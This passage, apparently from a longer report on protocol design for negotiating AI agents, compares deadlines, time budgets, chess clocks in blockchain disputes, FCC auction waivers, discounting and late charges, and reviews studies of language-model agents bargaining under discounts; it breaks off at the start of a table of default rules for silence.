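When the parties are only dividing a fixed surplus, extra time may help them reach a deal, but it doesn't create any value, and every further minute of haggling is a loss. Time can be more useful when each side has information that would help them make a good joint choice.

In *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (2011), Damiano, Li and Suen worked out the best deadline for talks of this kind. One of their examples is two firms choosing a common technical standard. Suppose a good standard is worth 100 more to each firm than a poor one, and a firm gains an extra 40 if its own standard wins. Each firm knows only whether its own standard is good, and at most one of the two standards is. Either firm can concede at any moment. Delay costs both firms money, and if time runs out, a coin flip decides. Neither firm can pay the other to concede.

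A firm with a poor standard should concede if the other standard is good, because it would gain 100 and give up only 40. But if both standards are poor, it would rather have its own. It therefore insists on its own standard if it puts the chance that both are poor above

(100 − 40) / 100 = 60%.

Delay can change that estimate, because a firm with a good standard never concedes, while a firm with a poor one may concede at some point. The longer the other side holds out, the more likely its standard is good.

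As the deadline gets close, firms with poor standards hold out. If a firm now thinks that the other standard is probably good, it concedes just before time runs out. Damiano and colleagues call this stalling, and a longer deadline would only increase the loss it causes. If the firm still thinks that both standards are probably poor, it never concedes and the coin toss decides. In this deadlock, a longer deadline helps because it allows more time for concessions before the firms start holding out.

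The best deadline depends on the initial estimate. Below 60%, firms with poor standards concede at once, so the best deadline is zero. At intermediate levels, it is just long enough for suspicion to fall to the point where these firms will concede at the end. At very high levels, it is zero again, because the loss from waiting would exceed the value of the information.

The best deadline in this model doesn't eliminate stalling. At the intermediate levels, firms with poor standards hold out through the final stretch and concede only at the deadline. The deadline is best because it gives the parties the highest expected payoff after losses from delay, not because it makes delay unprofitable.

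### Public, hidden and random endings

Public deadlines are easy to exploit because everyone knows when the last moment will come. Damiano and colleagues describe a 2004 model by Yildiz in which bargainers hold out because they are too optimistic about how strong they will be at the deadline. They settle shortly before a known deadline, but this last-minute rush disappears when they are unsure of the deadline's timing.

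A hidden time limit creates that uncertainty only while it stays secret. If a marketplace always ends its talks after 300 seconds, an agent that trades there every day will soon work this out, but a newcomer won't. The regular trader can then time an ultimatum that the newcomer doesn't expect. To avoid this, the referee has to draw a new limit for each negotiation.

Hidden limits also make planning harder for honest agents. If the seller's agent knows it has 300 seconds, it can shorten its reasoning to fit. Otherwise, it may still be working on a good offer when the talks close.

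If the talks end at a random time, the agents can know the odds of an ending without knowing when it will come. Suppose the talks have a 1% chance of ending in each second, which has the same effect on expected gains as a discount factor of 0.99 per second. No agent can then be sure of sending the last offer, and every second of waiting puts the deal at risk. But if the buyer's agent could raise its share from 50 to 80 by stalling, it would still gain on average as long as the stall took no more than 46 seconds. An honest agent that needs 30 seconds to think would have a 26% chance of losing the deal.

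Uncertainty about the ending also doesn't guarantee that the parties will be reasonable. In *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (2016), Fanning studies bargainers who may face an obstinate opponent that never gives way. Reasonable bargainers then pretend to be obstinate and risk the deadline arriving before either side concedes. If each obstinate opponent sticks to one fixed demand, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution as such opponents become extremely rare. This is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. In the printer negotiation it would be 50 each, however impatient either side was.

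None of these endings always makes delay unprofitable. A public deadline, like the ten-minute limit discussed earlier, does not penalize an agent for a delay that ends in time. If time runs out, the other side loses the deal too, even if its agent answered every offer at once. With a random ending, the talks could end at any second, but the agent left waiting shares that risk. An overall deadline guarantees that the talks will end, but to make stalling unprofitable, a protocol also has to penalize the agent whose reply is late.

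## Deadlines for each reply and budgets of time

A reply deadline, unlike an overall deadline, can penalize only the late party. If the seller's agent offers a printer for 380 and the buyer's agent doesn't answer within the 60-second limit, only the buyer incurs the penalty. A time budget works the same way but limits the total time an agent spends on all its replies.

### When the clock starts and stops

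The referee should measure time on its own clock, because the agents' clocks may disagree and an agent could put a false time on its message. The simplest method is to start the clock when the referee forwards an offer and stop it when the answer comes back. The 60 seconds then include travel time, so if messages take two seconds each way, the agent has 56 seconds to think.

Other parts of a system can also use up an agent's time. Prebid, software that website publishers use to collect bids for advertising space, can use part of an auction's time for preliminary steps, such as checking a visitor's privacy consent, before it asks anyone for a bid. Bids can then miss the deadline because the visitor's browser is too busy to process them. A negotiation referee can avoid both problems by starting the clock only when it sends the offer and by recording when each reply arrives before processing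 it.

One deadline often falls within another. An agent with 60 seconds to reply may need to consult a price database, and it has to stop waiting for the database early enough to write and send its answer. Prebid makes the inner deadline shorter. The visitor's browser runs the auction, and a separate server collects some of the bids. By default, the server gets 75% of the auction's time, and it subtracts a safety buffer so that it answers before its own limit. In a 1,000-millisecond auction with a 50-millisecond buffer, the server would have to answer within 700 milliseconds.

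Without these margins, the server could meet its own deadline and still be too late for the browser, and the auction would lose every bid the server had collected. But each margin leaves less time for the work itself. If three nested systems each reserve a quarter of their time, the innermost gets only 42% of the original limit.

### How a reply deadline stops the last-second ultimatum

In the earlier example, the buyer's agent profited from a noon deadline by offering 310 too late for the seller's agent to counter. Suppose the referee instead allows ten turns of up to 60 seconds each. The buyer's agent can still wait until the last second of its turn to offer 310, but the seller's agent then has a full minute to answer with 380. The agent with the tenth turn still has the advantage of making the last offer, but neither agent can get that turn by waiting.

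The talks can last at most ten minutes. If the referee also closes them at a fixed time, one side can again issue an ultimatum by making an offer just before closing, which leaves the other side less than its full minute. A market that must finish by noon can avoid this by starting the talks no later than 11:50.

A reply deadline, like the ten-minute limit discussed earlier, doesn't penalize waits within the limit, so an agent can still gain by using all the time allowed on every turn.

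A short time limit on each reply can make the gain from delay very small. If the buyer's agent takes a full day for each of its five turns, a seller who pays $10 a day for storage loses $50, as much as the seller would gain from an even split. With a one-minute limit, five full turns cost the seller about 3 cents.

The gain from watching prices elsewhere shrinks more slowly. In the earlier example, holding an offer for a day was worth 15 to the buyer. If prices drift at random, the typical movement grows with the square root of time. A day has 1,440 minutes, so holding the offer for one minute is worth 15/√1,440, or about 0.40. That is small for a printer purchase, but it could matter to an agent that trades thousands of times a day.

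### Timeouts in advertising auctions

Real-time advertising auctions show how reply deadlines work in practice. When somebody opens a web page, an exchange asks bidders' servers for bids on showing that person an advertisement. There are no counter-offers, so a slow bidder cannot wear down an opponent as it might in bargaining. But the exchange has the same difficulty as a negotiator in telling why a reply is late.

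Google puts a deadline in each request for a bid. In *RTB Breakout*, a thread on a Google support forum, Yang (2025) asked about a timeout rate of 30%. A member of Google's staff called it "quite excessive" and suggested that the bidder's server might be too slow, or so overloaded that it was dropping requests, or that the bidder might have chosen not to bid and sent nothing. All of these produce the same timeout error.

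A bidder that doesn't want to bid can avoid the error by sending an empty reply, which Google's *Troubleshoot callout filtering* describes as a correct way to decline to bid. Negotiation protocols can likewise let agents quickly refuse an offer without proposing another price, so that an agent with nothing new to offer doesn't need to stay silent.

Google also reduces the number of requests it sends to bidders whose replies are too often late or invalid. According to Google's *Callout Quota System*, this throttling lowers the number gradually until it or the error rate reaches an acceptable level, and adjusts within minutes when the error rate changes. Google advises throttled bidders to check that their network error rate is below 15%.

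A bidder with an isolated fault loses the auctions it was too late for, but throttling hardly affects it, because a few errors in a large volume of replies barely change its error rate. During a long outage, a bidder also loses the chance to bid in other auctions, though the number of requests it receives can recover soon after the fault ends. Prebid's blunter remedy lets publishers name slow bidders that an auction won't wait for. Prebid recommends checking geography first, because bidders with servers in the northern hemisphere can look slow to users in the southern hemisphere.

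A marketplace for negotiating agents could copy this by introducing habitually late agents to fewer trading partners. The penalty would matter to a dealer who trades every day but would hardly affect a buyer who needs one printer. A penalty based on an error rate also allows selective stalling. If the marketplace tolerated lateness in 5% of negotiations, a dealer could stall in the few where delay was most profitable and answer promptly in the rest.

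### One budget for ten replies

An agent whose thinking time varies can miss a reply deadline even if most of its replies are fast. Suppose an agent has to make ten replies. Nine take 10 seconds each, and one, to an unusual offer, takes 120 seconds. Under a limit of 30 seconds per reply, the agent misses the deadline on the unusual offer, even though it used only a third of the allowed time on each of the others. Under a budget of 300 seconds for all ten replies, it finishes on time, having used 210 seconds.

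The table compares this agent with an opponent that could make every reply in 10 seconds but stalls.

| Agent | Time taken | Limit of 30 seconds per reply | Budget of 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with one hard reply | 9 × 10 + 120 = 210 | Fails | Passes |
| Stalls a little on every reply | 10 × 30 = 300 | Passes | Passes |
| Stalls once, for as long as possible | 9 × 10 + 210 = 300 | Fails | Passes |

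Both rules let the opponent stall for a total of 200 seconds without penalty. The reply deadline splits this time into ten waits of 20 seconds, while the budget lets the opponent use it all at once. A single long wait is valuable when the gain from waiting depends on reaching a particular moment. If a rival shop will publish new prices in three minutes, an agent with 200 seconds left can hold an offer until it has seen them.

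The designer can shorten the opponent's longest stall by capping the time for each reply as well as the total. With a cap of 150 seconds per reply, the longest stall falls from 200 seconds to 140, and the honest agent still passes. With a cap below 120 seconds, the honest agent would fail again.

An opponent can also exploit a time budget. An agent with only 15 seconds left for its last two replies may have to accept a poor offer because it has no time to evaluate it. If the opponent can see both clocks, it can save its most complicated proposal until then. Even if the referee keeps the clocks private, the opponent can estimate the remaining time from how long earlier replies took.

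### Chess clocks in blockchain disputes

Protocols for settling disputes on blockchains have to deal with participants who deliberately run down their opponents' time. To save work, some blockchains let outside computers process transactions and report the results. Anyone can dispute a result by posting a deposit and a rival claim. The two sides then take turns narrowing their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which the blockchain checks. An honest party wins if it can make all its moves in time, so a dishonest one has a strong reason to make it run out of time.

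Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) point out in *Dave* that an adversary could stall a dispute forever if there were no deadlines, but could exploit deadlines by blocking an honest party's messages until that party missed one. Their dispute protocol, also called Dave, assumes that an adversary can block messages for only a limited total time, which designers usually take to be a week on the Ethereum blockchain.

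Let B be that total blocking time, M the few hours that both sides together need for all their moves in a match, and I the number of moves. If each move has its own deadline, every deadline has to allow an extra week, because the adversary might use all its blocking time on that one move. The adversary can then take a week over each of its own moves, which are half the total, so a match of 50 moves could last 25 weeks.

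A chess clock needs to allow for that week only once per side. Each side gets a budget of B + M/2, which runs down only when that side has to move. Dave uses a chess clock with a much smaller allowance, g, which Nehab and colleagues call the grace period.

| Time rule | Longest match | With B = 1 week, I = 50 and g = 50 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Separate deadline for each move | IB/2 + M | 25 weeks and a few hours |
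| Chess clock with the full allowance | 2B + M | 2 weeks and a few hours |
| Dave's chess clock | 2g + M | 100 hours and a few more |

Two weeks per round still adds up to a long delay if the adversary posts many false claims. A knockout contest halves the number of claims each round, so about a thousand claims take ten rounds, or 20 weeks. Dave's rounds are shorter, but an adversary can block an honest party for 50 hours and make it lose a match by timeout. Dave therefore keeps a claim after a single timeout, adds one to its tally of failures, and enters it in the next round.

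The tally works because the adversary must use at least g of its total blocking time B each time it makes an honest claim fail, so it can do this at most B/g times. With B at a week (168 hours) and g at 50 hours, B/g is a little over three, so blocking can explain at most three failures. Dave can therefore remove a claim after its fourth failure without establishing why any one match timed out.

The tally also has to work when an adversary plays its own claims against each other. If the adversary could choose the pairings, it could sacrifice half its claims to keep the other half free of failures. Dave prevents this by sorting the claims by their tallies and grouping those with similar numbers of failures.

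An adversary can still stall considerably under this rule. A shorter grace period shortens each round, but more failures could then be innocent. Nehab and colleagues calculated the grace period that minimizes the longest dispute when nobody blocks messages. With claims in groups of eight, 16 false claims could prolong a dispute to 16.7 days, and more than 4 billion could prolong it to 29.4. If the adversary also used its full week of blocking, these figures rose to 29.2 and 46.6 days. Each additional week of delay therefore requires a vast number of further claims.

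A marketplace could keep a similar tally of an agent's missed deadlines across many negotiations. It would need to know how much innocent lateness is possible, but outages at a model provider have no firm limit. If the marketplace allowed for an hour of outages a month and one lasted three hours, it could remove an honest agent. Missing a deadline can also do more harm in a negotiation than in Dave, where a claim that loses one match by running out of time gets another. A buyer who misses a deadline may lose the only suitable printer.

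### How much time an agent needs under attack

An adversary may also be able to pay to use up an honest party's time. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker that bribes the operators who assemble a blockchain's blocks to leave out the defender's messages. For each block, the defender offers a fee to have a message included, and the attacker can keep it out by offering at least as much. Only the side that wins the block pays.

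Let T be the number of blocks before time runs out, n the number of messages that the defender must get through, D the defender's money and A the attacker's. The attacker can guarantee a win if and only if

(T − n + 1) × D/n ≤ A.

The defender's best plan is to divide its money, D, equally among its n messages and offer D/n for each. The attacker can let n − 1 messages through but must win every other block. For example, a defender with $100 and ten messages to send offers $10 for each. If it has 20 blocks in which to send them, the attacker must win 11, which costs $110. With 100 blocks, the attacker must win 91, which costs $910.

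A designer can use the formula to choose a time allowance. If the attacker may have ten times as much money as the defender and the defender needs to send ten messages, the allowance has to be at least 110 blocks. But a party that isn't under attack can use the same allowance to stall, so the designer needs to balance protection against a rich attacker with the delay that every other user may face.

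Another defence is to provide more than one route for a message. Berger and colleagues found that if any of n block builders can include the message, an attacker needs almost n times as much money to be likely to win. In an ordinary negotiation, a second network connection to the referee could also protect an agent from faults on the first.

### Automatic waivers in spectrum auctions

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sells radio licences and permits in auctions that run for many rounds, each with a fixed closing time. A bidder might prefer to sit out the early rounds and learn from others' bids. To prevent this, the FCC's activity rule takes away some of a bidder's right to bid in later rounds if it doesn't bid enough in the current one.

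The FCC adopted the current rules for Auction 114, its next auction of FM radio permits, in July 2026, and bidding starts on February 2, 2027. Each permit counts for a certain number of bidding units. A bidder's upfront payment determines its eligibility, the most units it can be active on in one round. A bidder is active on a permit if it bids on it or already holds the highest bid. To keep its eligibility, it has to be active on permits whose units add up to that maximum. If a bidder with 1,000 units of eligibility is active on only 600, its eligibility can fall to 600 for the rest of the auction.

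Each bidder also has three waivers. If a bidder isn't active enough in a round to keep its eligibility, the bidding system automatically uses a waiver at the end of the round and leaves its eligibility unchanged. The FCC's May 2026 proposal describes waivers as mainly for "exigent circumstances" that prevent bidding, but bidders can use them as they choose. The same waiver covers a bidder with a broken connection and one that wants to watch a round before bidding again.

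The waivers are therefore a budget counted in turns, which lets each bidder stall for up to three rounds without penalty. A bidder that sits out a round could still find that the auction has closed, because it ends after the first round in which nobody places a new bid, and an automatic waiver doesn't count as a bid.

A budget counted in turns, unlike one counted in seconds, can deduct as much for a short fault as for a long one. In an FCC auction, a five-minute fault at the end of a round can use up a whole waiver, as can an outage that lasts the entire round. The FCC may also run several rounds a day. If it ran six, a bidder offline from the start would use its last waiver in the third round and could lose its eligibility in the fourth.

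The FCC has other ways to deal with technical failures. Bidders can place bids by telephone, though it advises them to allow at least ten minutes for the call. The FCC can also delay or suspend an auction because of a technical obstacle and restart it from the current round or an earlier one, under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Competitive bidding mechanisms*. The Auction 114 rules explicitly list network interruptions among these obstacles. The decision is entirely up to the FCC, which warned in its May proposal that it would not suspend bidding as a substitute for waivers. A bidder whose own equipment fails can rely on its waivers but has no right to a suspension.

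Waivers are less suitable when prices depend on knowing who is still interested. In the FCC's clock auctions, the system announces a price for each licence and raises it while more bidders want the licence than can have it. One of these auctions, Auction 113, ended in June 2026 with bids of more than $3.5 billion (Neenan, 2026, *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion*). Its rules did not let bidders claim waivers, because waivers would have made demand uncertain. Bidders could instead leave proxy instructions, such as to keep bidding for a licence until its price reached $1,800, and the system placed those bids even if the bidder was offline.

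The FCC's July 2026 proposal for its next big auction of mobile spectrum also relied on proxy instructions. That auction will begin on April 27, 2027 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule*). A buyer's agent could protect itself similarly by telling the referee to accept any price up to 345 if the agent doesn't answer in time. The referee would have to keep that figure secret, as the FCC does with proxy instructions, because a seller that learned it could ask for 345. The instruction wouldn't help if the seller's agent proposed terms it didn't cover, such as a lower price without a warranty.

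## Making the deal worth less as time passes

Reply deadlines and time budgets let an agent wait for free until its time runs out. Discounting makes every period of waiting cost something. If the discount factor is 0.9 per round, a share of 50 is worth 50 in the first round, 45 in the second and 40.5 in the third. In general, a share x agreed in round t is worth

x × δᵗ⁻¹.

The two parties can have different discount factors. A party with a factor close to 1 loses little by waiting, and economists call it patient.

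### How discounting divides the surplus

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved the alternating-offers game for two parties who know both discount factors and have no final round. Agent 1, which makes the first offer, has discount factor d1, and agent 2 has d2. Let x be the share of the surplus that agent 1 gets if its own offer is accepted, and y the share that agent 2 gets if its own offer is accepted. Each agent faces the same game every time its turn to offer comes, so x and y don't change from round to round.

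Agent 2 will accept anything worth at least as much to it as waiting one round for y. Agent 1 therefore offers it exactly d2·y. By the same reasoning, agent 2 would offer agent 1 exactly d1·x. This gives two equations:

1 − x = d2·y and 1 − y = d1·x.

Solving them gives the first proposer's share, in the form that Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, also use:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2).

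If both factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53 of the printer's surplus of 100. If the first proposer's factor is 0.95 and the other's is 0.8, it gets 0.2/0.24, or about 83. Patience matters far more than the first move here, because the more patient agent would still get about 79 if the other agent started.

The agents agree in the first round because neither can gain by refusing. When both factors are 0.9, the second agent's share is 47.4. If it refused, it could get 52.6 a round later, but that would be worth only 47.4 now. The first agent can work this out and has no reason to offer less, since a refusal would shrink what is left to divide.

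### A risk of breakdown instead of a discount

A chance that the talks collapse acts like a discount, as with the random endings discussed earlier. *Alternating-Offer Bargaining Games over the Gaussian Interference Channel* (Liu and Erkip, 2010) studies two radio users negotiating how to share a channel. Whenever one rejects an offer, a third user may step in and end the talks for good. If that happens after 10% of rejections and disagreement is worth nothing, the formula gives the same 53 as a discount factor of 0.9, and the two users again agree in round 1.

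Liu and Erkip let the risk depend on whose offer was rejected. As both risks approach zero, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, which for the printer is an even split.

Discounting lowers the value of every late deal, while a risk of breakdown leaves most late deals at full value and prevents the rest. When talks break down, a party loses only what it would have gained over its disagreement outcome. If the seller has another buyer ready to pay 340, losing this deal at 350 costs it 10.

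### Impatience and imposed discounts

A deal loses some value over time even without a rule, because the seller has money tied up in the printer and the buyer can't print until it has one. A protocol can discount later deals further. This is easiest in a competition, where the organisers decide how to score each deal.

Williams (2012), in *Practical Strategies for Agent-Based Negotiation in Complex Environments*, designed agents for the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an international contest between negotiation programs. The competition measured time by the clock rather than in rounds, so an agent lost value even while computing its next move. Williams's most advanced agent predicted an opponent's future concessions from its past offers, worked out when their discounted value would peak, and set its own pace accordingly. In the most heavily discounted scenarios, its results were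 on average 2.3% better than the next best agent's.

That calculation can favour waiting even under a heavy discount. Suppose the buyer's agent predicts that the seller's agent will offer it a share of 40 now, rising by 10 each minute. With a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, the buyer's agent does best by accepting after about five and a half minutes, when a share of 95 is worth 53. With a factor of 0.75, the share of 50 offered after one minute would be worth only 37.5, so the agent should accept 40 at once. A designer who wants to rule out waiting must therefore make the discount steep enough to outweigh the fastest concessions an opponent might make.

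Outside a competition, a referee would find it hard to impose a true discount. It can't make a printer worth less, and it can't multiply the surplus by 0.9 because it doesn't know either side's reservation value. It does know the price, so it could charge a percentage of that. But a 10% fee on a price of $350 is $35, which is more than a third of this deal's surplus and might exceed the whole surplus of another. In practice, a referee can most easily charge by the round or by the minute.

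### Fixed costs and stepped schedules

Rubinstein also analysed a fixed cost per round, which in theory can divide the surplus much more unevenly than a discount. Suppose the surplus is $100 and each round costs the buyer $1 and the seller $2. If the buyer's agent could expect $60 on its next turn, the seller's agent would have to offer it $59 in the round before, keeping $41. One round earlier, the seller's agent would accept $39, leaving the buyer $61. Each repetition of this reasoning raises the buyer's share by another $1, until the buyer, moving first, gets the full $100.

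A referee that charges both sides the same fee doesn't change which side loses less by waiting. If the fee is $1 each and the seller also pays $1 for storage, that extra $1 alone determines the division in this model. If the two sides' costs are exactly equal, the model allows almost any division.

A stepped schedule leaves the value unchanged for a while and then cuts it. This is easy to explain and usually doesn't penalize short delays, but each step works like a small deadline. Suppose the surplus falls from 100 to 80 at 11:50, and the agents expect to split whatever remains evenly. Just before 11:50, the buyer's agent can offer the seller 40. The seller's agent has no time to counter and can't expect more than 40 afterwards, so it accepts, and the buyer gets 60. That is 10 more than an even split of 100 would give the buyer, or half the size of the step. Four steps of 5 would limit the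 gain from each ultimatum to 2.5, and a smooth decline would eliminate it.

### Why a shared discount can reward the late party

A delay cost that falls on both parties, whatever its shape, has a serious flaw, because one party can still gain more from a better price than the delay costs it. Suppose the agents would have agreed on 350 at once, but the seller needs cash before the weekend. The buyer's agent stays silent for two days, and the seller then accepts 320. The table shows what each side keeps under different rules, assuming the same final price.

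| Rule | Late buyer | Punctual seller |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt deal, for comparison | 50 | 50 |
| Shared discount factor of 0.9 a day | 64.8 | 16.2 |
| Fixed cost of 10 a day for each side | 60 | 0 |
| Shared cut of 20%, starting on day 3 | 80 | 20 |
| Charge of 15 a day on the late party alone | 50 | 20 |

Under the shared discount, the delay destroys 19 of the surplus, but the buyer still gains 14.8 from it. To make the delay unprofitable, the discount would have to reduce the buyer's 80 to 50, which requires a daily factor of 0.79 or lower. The punctual seller would then get 12.5.

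When everything is known and nobody delays, a heavy shared discount reduces the advantage of patience and increases the advantage of making the first offer. Suppose the buyer's own discount factor is 0.99 and the seller's is 0.95. The buyer gets about 84% of the deal's value if its agent moves first and 83% if it moves second. If the protocol multiplies both factors by 0.8, the buyer gets about 60% when it moves first and only 48% when it moves second. But with this discount, the pair also loses a fifth of the deal's value if one reply is late, whatever the reason.

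### How fast a charge on the late party has to grow

A charge on the late party alone avoids punishing the punctual one. As explained earlier, an agent that could answer on time won't stall if the charge at least matches the gain from every delay. But an agent may already be late through no fault of its own, and then have to choose between answering now and waiting longer. Let g(t) be its expected gain from being t minutes late, and c(t) the charge by then. If it is s minutes late, stopping is the better choice only if

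c(t) − c(s) ≥ g(t) − g(s) for every t > s.

At every moment, the charge has to grow at least as fast as the gain.

In the earlier example, an agent could gain 3 by waiting five minutes and 10 by waiting ten, and a charge of 1 per minute was enough to deter it if it could answer promptly. But if a fault delays the agent for five minutes, waiting another five would raise its gain by 7 and its charge by only 5, so it would keep waiting after the fault ended. A charge of 1.4 per minute removes that incentive. If the charge stops growing at some maximum, the incentive returns, as it would with a flat charge.

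Some gains grow too suddenly for a small charge per minute to offset, such as the $22 gained from a two-minute silence just before a noon deadline. A reply deadline removes that gain more cheaply than the $11 a minute needed to cancel it. The gain from watching prices elsewhere can also exceed the charge briefly, because it rises fastest at the start. In the printer example, though, a charge of $1 a minute limits the profit to 4 cents, from a wait of about two seconds.

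The size of the charge needed also depends on who receives it. If the seller pays $10 a day for storage and the buyer loses nothing by waiting, a charge on the buyer that goes to the referee has to be $10 a day for both sides to lose equally. If the charge goes to the seller, $5 is enough, because the buyer loses $5 a day and the seller's loss falls to $5. But the seller's agent then profits from slowing the buyer's agent down. An honest agent with a slow model also has to pay the charge, whoever receives it.

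### When waiting shows that a party is in a strong position

Immediate agreement depends on each side knowing what the other stands to gain. When they don't know, a bargainer can use delay to convey information. In Admati and Perry's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1987), bargainers choose how long to wait between offers, and some wait to show that they are in a strong position. This delay persists even when the minimum time between offers is very short, so faster computers wouldn't remove it.

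Cramton, in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (1992), extended the idea to a buyer and a seller who both have private information. A party that stands to gain a lot from the deal loses more by waiting, so it concedes earlier than one that stands to gain little. The two always trade if a deal would benefit both, but only after a delay that makes the deal worth less to them.

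An example shows why the signal is believable. The seller doesn't know whether the buyer is keen and would pay up to 400, or reluctant and would pay at most 340. The seller's agent asks for 350 if the reply is prompt, but accepts 320 after a wait long enough to convince it that the buyer is reluctant. The buyer's discount factor is 0.9 a day. A keen buyer gains 50 by paying 350 at once, or 80 by paying 320 later. After four and a half days, that 80 is worth only about 50, so a keen buyer no longer benefits from pretending to be reluctant. A reluctant buyer can't accept 350, but its gain of 20 at the lower price is still worth about 12.5 after the wait. A message saying "we can't pay more than 340" would prove nothing, because a keen buyer could send it too.

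Adding a charge for lateness can shorten the wait. If the charge totals $10, a keen buyer stops pretending to be reluctant sooner, and a wait of 2.7 days is enough to convince the seller. The reluctant buyer then keeps $5 instead of $12.50. At $15 a day, however, the charge would reach about $20 before the wait became convincing, and the reluctant buyer's gain would by then be worth only about $17. That buyer would walk away, and a sale with a potential surplus of $40 would be lost. The charge fails here because it takes the same amount from both types of buyer, whereas discounting takes more from the one with more to gain.

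Limiting delay used as a signal can harm even the party left waiting. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Wickelgren, 2009), the seller can stop bargaining and sell elsewhere, which limits how far a buyer with a low valuation can use delay to show it. Buyers with high valuations then no longer always accept at once, and the seller can end up worse off than without the option. A late charge limits delay differently, but it could have a similar effect by making the signal too expensive.

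Buyers can sometimes show reluctance without delaying. Bac (2000), in *Signaling bargaining power*, found that a buyer of consumable goods can do so by offering to buy only part of what is for sale, in some cases without any loss. A buyer of toner cartridges could ask for 20 of the 100 on offer. For durable goods, such as a printer, buyers with high discount factors still rely on delay. Penalizing delay would therefore lose less information in markets where agents can make partial offers.

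### The case for allowing delay

In contrast, Winoto (2007) proposes in *Modified Bargaining Protocols for Automated Negotiation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* that a protocol should let agents delay on purpose. Existing platforms may treat a long silence as a lost connection and end the talks. Winoto would add a waiting signal, a message an agent can send to keep the negotiation open while it holds back its answer.

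Under this protocol, a buyer's agent can accept, make a counter-offer or wait. It waits if the expected gain from waiting, discounted for time and for the risk that the seller leaves, is larger than the gain from accepting or countering. Winoto describes several ways this can happen. The item may become more valuable to the buyer, or a better seller may appear. The buyer may be unsure what the item is worth and expect to know more soon. Or the seller's agent may have claimed that its price is far below the market, and the buyer's agent needs time to check past sales.

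Winoto proves that agents that look one round ahead and maximise their own expected gain prefer a protocol that allows delay. This is limited support for allowing delay, because an agent will generally welcome an extra option for itself, including the option to stall. Winoto acknowledges that delay may reduce the two sides' joint gain. Simulations in Winoto's thesis found a higher total surplus with delay, but they assumed that the surplus grows over time, whereas in the printer negotiation it is fixed at 100.

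The proposal is most convincing when an agent needs time to check claims, because an agent that has to answer at once may accept a bad deal or refuse a good one. The referee could also combine a waiting signal with a late charge by letting an agent announce that it needs ten more minutes and charging it for them. The other side would know that the agent was still running, but not what it was doing with the time.

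### Do language-model agents respond to discounts?

The most direct evidence comes from *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), which reports on 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer took turns proposing a quantity and a payment for goods that the buyer would resell. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. If they failed to agree within ten rounds, both got nothing. Each agent's prompt included both discount factors and the formula for applying them.

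The main experiment had 2,160 negotiations, in which each model played against itself. Liang and Xu found that the models needed 2.98 rounds on average, while rational agents would need 1.25 according to a game-theoretic benchmark.

| Discount factors (buyer, seller) | Average rounds | Surplus kept after discounting | Surplus kept in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 3.39 | 74.7% | 97.5% |
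| 0.7, 0.9 | 3.09 | 63.8% | 96.1% |
| 0.4, 0.9 | 2.63 | 61.2% | 95.4% |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 2.82 | 65.3% | 96.7% |

The agents settled sooner when delay reduced the deal's value more, but not nearly soon enough. With a discount factor of 0.4, the buyer lost 60% of its remaining value each round, yet the talks still lasted more than two and a half rounds. In a separate test, the talks lasted 3.39 rounds with a discount factor of 0.9 for both sides and 4.02 rounds without discounting.

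Discounting also moved the division of the surplus in the direction predicted by theory, but not as far. A buyer much less patient than the seller got 40% of the surplus instead of the predicted 13%, and a much more patient buyer got 71% instead of 91%. The models tended toward an even split, so an agent gains less from being patient.

The strongest model from each company took 3.25 rounds on average, compared with 2.75 for the weakest. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, the talks lasted 0.43 rounds longer than with the roles reversed, and the seller's profit averaged $931 instead of $680. At a discount factor of 0.9, the extra time would reduce the seller's profit by only about 4%. Liang and Xu attribute the higher profit to GPT-5.2's tendency to hold out, which a shared discount is supposed to discourage.

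A principal can also give its agent a discount factor that differs from its own. Liang and Xu tested this by changing the factor in the prompts and calculating profits with the principal's true one. When a seller's true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more if the prompts gave it as 0.9. When the true factor was 0.9, sellers did best with every model if the prompts gave the true factor, but five of the nine models did better as buyers if the prompts gave a lower one. A protocol's discount therefore affects an agent's behaviour only through instructions the principal controls, although the principal still bears the real cost of delay.

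Shapira and colleagues collected about 33,700 bargaining games between 13 models, with discount factors from 0.8 to 1. Their main results don't isolate the effect of the discount factor. When each side knew the other's discount factor, the agents kept 1 to 3 percentage points less of the surplus than when they didn't, although Rubinstein's model would suggest quick agreement in that case.

Miscalculation explains some of the gap between models and theory, at least for older models. In *STRIDE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o bargain with a known deadline and discount factors between 0.5 and 1. It reached the theoretical outcome in at most half of the games without help, and in 74% to 91% when it had tools that worked backward from the deadline.

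Outside bargaining, the results are mixed. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) has agents decide repeatedly whether to give up some of their own payoff to help one another. It compared discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, and most models cooperated more when future payoffs counted for more. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Most, including several reasoning models, didn't consistently become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose or the delay shortened.

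All the bargaining experiments measured delay in rounds, so an agent that took ten minutes to reply lost no more than one that took a second. The experiments therefore don't show whether a penalty for elapsed time would make language-model agents answer faster. They also applied the discount to both sides rather than only to a late party.

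## What happens when a party stays silent

Besides a charge for lateness, the protocol needs a default for what the referee does when a reply deadline passes without a reply. The choice is easy for advertising exchanges, which can treat silence as no bid and sell to someone else. Two negotiating agents can deal only with each other, so the default can determine who gets the surplus.

### Five possible defaults

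Suppose the buyer's agent has offered 320 for the printer, the seller's agent has asked for 380, and both expect to settle at 350. The buyer's agent has 60 seconds to answer and sends nothing. The table shows what each side would get under five defaults.

| Default | Silent buyer | Seller | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
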